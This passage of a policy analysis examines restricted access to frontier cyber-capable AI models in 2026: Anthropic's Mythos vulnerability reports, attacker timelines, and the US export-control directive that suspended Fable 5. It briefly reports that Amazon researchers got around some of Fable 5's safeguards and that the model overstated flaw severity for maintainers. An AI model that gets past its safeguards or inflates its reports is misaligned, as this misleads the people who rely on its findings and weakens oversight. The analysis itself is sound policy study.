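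There is better evidence that others sometimes fixed a flaw before Anthropic reported it, in which case Mythos Preview added nothing to the repair. In June, VulnCheck pointed to several ledger entries for which a patch seemed to predate Anthropic's report. It also described a flaw in OpenSSL, another cryptography library, that AISLE had found and helped to fix well before Anthropic reported it.

VulnCheck's claim about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic's headline accuracy of 94.2 per cent covers only the findings that the outside firms reviewed, about a sixth of the total, and counts a real bug as correct even if someone had already reported it or the maintainer sees no reason to fix it. Of the 5,087 reports that reached maintainers, Anthropic sent 3,225 without this review, often because maintainers had asked for everything, and it warns that these may contain false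 alarms.

Daniel Stenberg, the lead maintainer of the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and has published 34 of them. Of those 34, 19 described no vulnerability, six described a minor one and nine were still awaiting a decision, so about three-quarters of the 25 he had settled were wrong. Curl is only one heavily studied program, so its error rate can't be applied to others, and Mythos may find more in code that fewer people have examined. But somebody had to read all 34 reports. In late October, curl began to require people to report low- and medium-severity problems in public, because of what Stenberg called an "avalanche" of reports from all sources.

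The model also tends to overstate the severity of flaws. KIberblick cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5 per cent of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. When nine out of ten flaws are marked as urgent, the ratings do little to help maintainers with limited time decide which to fix first.

In October, Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service for open-source projects that ask for regular scans. Their maintainers don't have to wait for outside reviewers, but they have to review the findings themselves. KIberblick's publisher runs a much smaller search service that checks every finding before reporting it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and says maintainers have fixed 80 per cent of them. The publisher has an interest in how its service compares, and 120 reports are far easier to check than 5,000. Still, those 96 repairs may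 do more good than a faster search that leaves thousands of reports unread.

Anthropic does not dispute that repairs have lagged. Two days after announcing the 129,000 flaws, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It has also put more money and staff into repairs, including a programme that sends engineers to organisations running critical infrastructure. Defenders with access have used their head start mainly to find flaws. The evidence of repair is strongest for companies' own code and weakest for the shared open-source software that many organisations without access depend on.

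### How long attackers had to wait

Attackers could obtain similar help by getting into the restricted programme, using a rival's product or running an open-weight model. At least one group of unauthorised users gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Bloomberg. Such a breach is less serious than theft of the model's weights, because the developer can still shut the intruders out. But the restriction had failed at a time when only a few dozen organisations were supposed to have access.

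Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecasts the progress of rivals and open-weight models. On 2 June, the company expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, a period that began in December 2026 and runs until June 2027. It warned that these companies could release the models without safeguards against misuse.

Available measurements suggest that parts of Anthropic's forecast were too slow. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests before Anthropic made the forecast, although OpenAI also restricts what most customers can do with its models. Open-weight models are the greater concern. AISI estimates that they trail by four to five months on narrow hacking tasks, so one should have matched Mythos Preview on those tasks by August or September. British and American tests of Kimi K3 suggest that open-weight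 models were further behind on harder work. Attackers may therefore have had a substitute for finding a single flaw by early autumn, but may still lack one that can take over a whole network.

These lags and the repair figures can be put into Commey's formula for the chance that protection arrives before attackers find a substitute. Suppose the average open-source report was three months old in November. If maintainers had patched 12 per cent by then, they were fixing flaws at a yearly rate of about 0.5. If attackers take five months on average to find a substitute, their yearly rate is 2.4. A one-year head start would then protect a given flaw only about 17 per cent of the time. For a company that takes two months on average to repair its own code and install the fix, the chance would be 71 per cent. The three-month age is a guess, and the 12 per cent counts patches released rather than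 installed, so the 17 per cent may well be too high. Even so, the same head start could be worthwhile for Mozilla and nearly useless for a small open-source project.

Reports of actual attacks are harder to interpret. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said attacks using AI had risen markedly since September, as criminals combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. It said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before but not new in kind, and that good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen.

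Critics of restriction can point out that these criminals did plenty of damage without a restricted model. Supporters can reply that the criminals used cheap open models because they could not get anything better, and that the attacks would have been worse if they could. The finding fits both arguments, but it has a clearer implication for admission rules. Resellers profit from accounts that passed whatever checks applied, which is a reason to monitor how approved customers use a model as well as who they are. A resold account for a public model is still subject to that model's classifiers, so one from a less restricted tier would be far more valuable.

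Another possible measure is how many flaws attackers exploit. VulnCheck estimates that they exploit about 1.4 per cent of recorded vulnerabilities, a share that has changed little even as the total has risen sharply. Of the 442 flaws it traced to Anthropic, it knows of two that attackers have exploited, or 0.45 per cent. At the usual rate, there would have been about six.

VulnCheck presents this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated, because attackers evidently had little use for what Mythos found. But a successful head start would also produce a low rate, because defenders would find and fix flaws before attackers could use them. Many of the 442 flaws are also recent, and exploitation can come later or go unnoticed. A stable share of 1.4 per cent is not entirely reassuring either, because if the number of recorded flaws doubles, so does the number that attackers exploit.

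One of the two exploited flaws was in Ghost, a program for publishing websites and newsletters. It let people read a site's database without signing in. If attackers began using the flaw after the fix was released, only sites that had not updated were exposed, and the failure would have been in installing the fix rather than in finding the flaw.

### Reported misuse in biology

There is much less public evidence from biology than from cybersecurity, partly because biological defences have no equivalent of a software patch that outsiders can count. The main case is from September, when CBS News reported Anthropic's announcement that it had blocked scientists over possible weapons-related work.

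There are good reasons for caution about that account. Anthropic had to guess the scientists' purpose from their requests, and it was judging its own evidence. A company that sells access to restricted models benefits when people believe that the danger is real and that its monitoring works. Blocking someone also doesn't establish that the model would have given them uplift, since a trained scientist might have found the same information in the published literature within a day.

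If Anthropic's suspicion was right, however, the case shows a weakness in programmes that rely on checking identity, because a scientist at a real institution would pass many of the checks that stop an anonymous amateur. That is a reason to approve high-risk work project by project. The case does not show how many other users went unnoticed.

### What open release would have changed

These results do not show what would have happened if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. The 129,000 flaws are not a benefit of restriction, because Cloudflare and Mozilla could have found the same flaws if the model had been on general sale, and so could thousands of organisations that Anthropic left out. Anthropic's free credits and shared tools probably led partners to search harder than paying customers would have, but it could have offered those alongside an open release. Restriction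 added time in which attackers did not have the model, and the value of that time depends on the attacks it prevented, which nobody can count.

The losses from restricting access are just as hard to see. A hospital that was hacked during the summer might have found the flaw in May if it had had access to Mythos Preview, or it might never have looked. Attack statistics for 2026 can't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because open-weight models also improved that year, closed models became cheaper, and publicity about Mythos led many organisations to examine their systems with the models they already had.

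Because Anthropic admitted members in stages, researchers could make a partial comparison between those admitted in April and similar organisations that joined in June or October. They could measure how long serious flaws went unfixed and how many break-ins each group suffered. They would have to match the groups carefully, because Anthropic first chose large technology companies with strong security teams, which would probably have had fewer break-ins anyway.

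Anthropic could avoid that problem by scanning projects in random order when more open-source projects apply to OSS Scanner than it can scan at once. A year later, researchers could take all the flaws anyone had found in the projects scanned early and in those scanned later, and compare how many in each group attackers had exploited before a fix was installed. If attackers normally exploit 1.4 per cent of flaws and early scanning halved that, researchers would need about 3,300 flaws in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, and more if the flaws were concentrated in a few projects. Anthropic has already reported over 5,000 flaws, so such a trial is feasible.

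The lottery would measure how much early access helps defenders, but not how much open release would help attackers. The best chance to measure that will come when an open-weight model first matches Mythos Preview on long attacks as well as narrow tasks. Researchers could then compare attacks that depend on newly found software flaws, where such a model should help most, with attacks that rely on stolen passwords, where it should help less. If the first kind rose sharply and the second did not, the model would be the likely cause. The rise would probably understate the harm an April release would have done, because defenders will have had many more months to fix flaws. The comparison also requires insurers, security firms and government agencies to begin recording, before the model arrives, how each intruder got in.

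## When the US government decided who could have access

In June 2026 the US government restricted models that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to sell. The companies did not choose these restrictions, so their commercial motives can't explain them. This removes one of the main difficulties in judging the companies' own programmes. But a government can have motives besides safety, such as punishing a company it dislikes or favouring domestic businesses.

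### A voluntary order

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He told agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and could work with officials to select those partners. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public might wait longer.

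Trump had planned to sign an order in late May but called off the ceremony, saying he worried the order would hurt the United States in its competition with China. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days for the review, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*. The final order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licence requirement on two such models.

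### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On the evening of 12 June, three days after releasing Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. He instructed the company to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any other country, or to any "foreign person" wherever they were (News Times, 2026). The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, unless they were permanent residents.

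Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it took both models offline for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards.

On 26 June Lutnick restored some organisations' access to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he dropped the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex to his letter, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. He kept the right to change the list "at any time". The list included more than 100 American companies and other organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Anthropic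 said they operate and defend critical infrastructure.

Mythos 5, the less restricted model, therefore returned before Fable 5, which Anthropic had designed for the public. This order makes some sense for controlling risk, because officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, while anyone could sign up for Fable 5. But a hospital that was not on the list had access to neither model.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after Anthropic had withdrawn it. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block what Amazon had reported, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government testing. Lutnick said the two weeks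 of work with Anthropic had ensured that Fable had "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with officials on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, could have Mythos 5. The government thus kept some influence over access, though it no longer had legal control.

### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

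Also on 26 June, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 Sol, its most capable model at the time, but released it only to a small group. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the government had requested a limited preview and that OpenAI had told officials who was taking part. The Associated Press went further in *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, published by the Los Angeles Times, reporting that the administration had approved the roughly 20 customers. Letting officials veto customers is a much bigger concession than telling them who the customers are. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, evidently thought officials had a say in the selection, as he said he didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

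The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated Sol, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 models widely on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

OpenAI objected to making this kind of approval the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and network defenders. OpenAI has a commercial reason to object, since it loses sales when the government delays a model, but it is right that the restriction hurts defenders. Sol roughly matched Mythos Preview on a test of exploiting software flaws while using about a third as many output tokens, and only about 20 customers could use Sol during its preview.

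OpenAI's case is less clear-cut than Anthropic's because OpenAI also cited its own uncertainty about how people might misuse Sol as a reason for a phased release. It may have planned some limits anyway, though probably looser ones.

### Security, politics and trade

David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons for the June directive. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts his statement that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated a serious weakness in Fable 5's safeguards. By his account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and officials used export controls as a last resort. Anthropic replied that the weakness was narrow and exposed only minor flaws, and called the dispute a misunderstanding.

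If Sacks was right, an urgent order was defensible. A developer that has sold a model to the public has a strong financial reason to play down a fault in it, and an official can't wait months for a court while attackers exploit that fault. But urgency alone doesn't explain why the order was based on nationality. Such a rule may make sense against foreign intelligence services, but nationality is a poor test of who will misuse a model. American criminals are as dangerous as foreign ones, and a British hospital's security team is no threat to the United States.

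There were also grounds to suspect a political motive. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised concerns about the use of AI in war. Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic had sued. Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June directive, and that the government reportedly did not plan similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, had warned when Trump signed the executive order that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

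Officials also restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later, without any comparable feud, which weakens this explanation. But they asked OpenAI to limit a model it had not yet released, whereas they ordered Anthropic to cut off existing customers. The public record doesn't show whether they treated Anthropic differently out of hostility or only because Fable 5 was already on sale and Anthropic had, according to Sacks, first turned down a request.

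A trade motive explains only some of the facts. The first organisations to get Mythos 5 back were all American, which gave them an advantage over foreign competitors. Just Security had observed in the spring that the narrow release of Mythos Preview left out European allies. But barring every foreign customer is a poor way to promote an American export. The security engineer Niels Provos argued that businesses, especially abroad, would now keep an open-weight model in reserve because they could not rely on American suppliers. If many did so, the directive would have helped the Chinese developers whose progress worried Trump. Officials may have restored access to American organisations first because they were easier to check.

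### What evidence of added risk was public

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the directive. He argued in an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos*, that Fable 5 had done nothing in Amazon's tests that other public models, including Chinese ones, could not do. If so, this weakness added almost no risk beyond what those models already posed. Stamos works for Corridor, an AI security company, so he is not a complete outsider, but he had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research.

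The government published little that others could use to test his argument. Lutnick did not explain in his letter why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had provided only verbal evidence of a possible weakness.

The most specific public evidence came from Anthropic, which gave the tasks in Amazon's report to other models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 were among those that found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to show how one of the flaws could be exploited, and all eight models Anthropic tried could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Amazon and the government both had the report and could have repeated the comparison.

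This is good evidence that what Amazon obtained added little risk, but it doesn't show what a more persistent attacker might have obtained. The danger was that the same weakness would give people access to abilities that only Mythos-class models had. Anthropic said the weakness exposed no such abilities, and Stamos said Amazon had never claimed it did. The danger was enough to justify investigating the weakness, and perhaps a brief suspension during testing, but it is a weak reason for keeping hundreds of millions of people from the model for 19 days.

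Stamos's argument doesn't apply to Mythos 5. He accepted that Mythos was probably the best model for finding flaws and was especially good at writing working exploits, which fits Anthropic's test results. Mythos 5 could clearly add risk, but Anthropic had already limited it to partners it trusted, so the directive mainly took it away from defenders.

Ben Thompson of Stratechery thought it didn't matter much whether Mythos was powerful enough to justify the government's action, because the next model would be, or the one after that. He may be right, and AISI's results since then support his prediction. That is a reason to prepare a good procedure for restricting future models, but it doesn't show that Fable 5 was dangerous in June.

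### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department confidentially tell one company that it needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately and without public consultation. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Extending export controls to AI models and to providing access to them was unprecedented, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

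Sending a model's weights abroad is an export in the usual sense, but Anthropic's customers receive only the model's answers. Under a rule on "deemed exports", releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt is hardly a release, since the user sees neither the weights nor the source code, and the department had earlier classed cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

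The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can distil a model from its answers, so access gives away the technology. According to the law review, this argument is also doubtful, because the deemed-export rule doesn't cover compiled programs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct something like the source code from them. Rozenshtein suggests instead treating particular answers as controlled technology if they contain information needed for a cyberattack. That might justify blocking those answers for foreigners, but it is a weaker justification for banning all use, including for recipes and homework.

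Lutnick also relied on a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China, yet he restricted foreigners of every nationality. In January the House of Representatives had passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. The department's case would be much easier to make if the bill became law. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, so the question may remain undecided.

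### The trusted-partner list

Officials kept a role in choosing customers after June. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reports confusion about the "trusted partner" programme and says that belonging to it may be one of the most sought-after memberships in corporate America.

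The administration finished the framework promised in the executive order by its 1 August deadline, then decided not to publish it. Staff went over it with selected companies on 4 August. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that it was unclear who would count as a trusted partner, or whether any foreign government would qualify.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the review, developers must limit their employees' access to the model and keep detailed logs of who uses it.

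Open-weight models are exempt, which is realistic for models that people have already downloaded. But an open-weight model needs checking before release more than a closed one does, because a developer can still add safeguards to a closed model afterwards. The exemption also lets attackers' open-weight substitutes improve while officials hold back models that defenders could use. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said he wanted defenders to have the technology "as quickly and at scale as possible", as quoted in CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI* (2026). That would require clear and generous rules for trusted partners.

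In September, more than 25 organisations from the political left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), they argued that secrecy protects the biggest laboratories, because smaller and open-source developers had mostly been left out of the briefings. Classifying the hacking test may be justified, since developers could train models to pass it and attackers could learn from it, but those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing partners such as hospitals or banks.

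The US government also reviews applications for Specialized Access, Anthropic's highest cyber tier, with the company. This is easier to defend than the June list, because the tier covers attacks on critical infrastructure, and officials may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't. But a rejected team may struggle to find out whether the company or the government objected.

The administration's latest initiative concerns how companies monitor their models more than who may use them. On 29 September, six companies signed an accord that calls for internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal means of enforcement. On 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA's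 *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Auditors could in principle also examine decisions to refuse access, but the published milestones don't include this.

### Who answers for a refusal

A customer who can't get a restricted model has different remedies depending on who made the decision.

| | Company programme | June export controls | Government's choice of trusted partners |
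|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons | At the company's discretion | Lutnick gave no specific basis | No published criteria |
| Ways to challenge a refusal | Reapply, or try a competitor | Anthropic could seek a licence, and those affected could sue | The executive order creates no right that anyone can enforce in court |
| Who is accountable | Executives, to owners and customers | The Commerce Secretary, to the president, Congress and the courts | Officials from several agencies, to the president and Congress |

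Government control looks more accountable in principle, because voters can remove a president and Congress can summon officials and change the law, while nobody outside Anthropic can overrule its reviewers. In practice, the checks in June were weak. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that no other agencies had formally reviewed the directive and that the law did not require them to. Members of Congress had written to Lutnick on 18 June with questions about this new use of export controls, but their letter didn't oblige him to change anything. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight" in AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

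Several agencies share responsibility for the voluntary reviews, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, questioned which agency would be responsible for testing. It also noted that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the agencies designing the process, had lost a third of its staff.

Stamos compared the directive to grounding an aircraft. When American regulators ground a Boeing plane, Boeing knows which rule it broke and what it must fix, but Anthropic had no written standard to meet. Days before the directive, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a dangerous model after an independent assessment, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic's objection in June was therefore only to how officials had used this power.

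Unlike a developer, a government can restrict several companies at once, so that customers refused by one can't get the same capability from another. This would make a restriction more effective against a real danger. If the danger weren't real, it would also make the restriction more harmful, because excluded defenders would have no alternative. The June directive gained little from this advantage because it applied to a single company while GPT-5.5 stayed on sale.

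### What other laws allow

None of the main European, British or state rules requires developers to choose users by identity or nationality, but some give authorities other powers over models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Under Article 93, the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine one that doesn't comply. A developer could use a verification programme to reduce risk under the Act, but the Act doesn't require one. Britain has relied mainly on voluntary testing by AISI, a research body rather than a regulator.

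Pillsbury (2026) notes that California and New York have both passed laws on frontier models. California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, but it lets them decide who gets access. In June, members of Congress were circulating a draft bill that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

Two federal bills would write parts of the emergency response into law. According to Rep. Ted Lieu's office, the AI Kill Switch Act would require developers to be able to slow or shut down an advanced model in an emergency. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require developers to report dangerous capabilities and security breaches to the Commerce Department within seven days, and the department would then have 48 hours to notify Congress of the most serious incidents. Under such a rule, Congress could have learned of a serious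 weakness in Fable 5 from the department, instead of having to ask Lutnick afterwards why he had acted.
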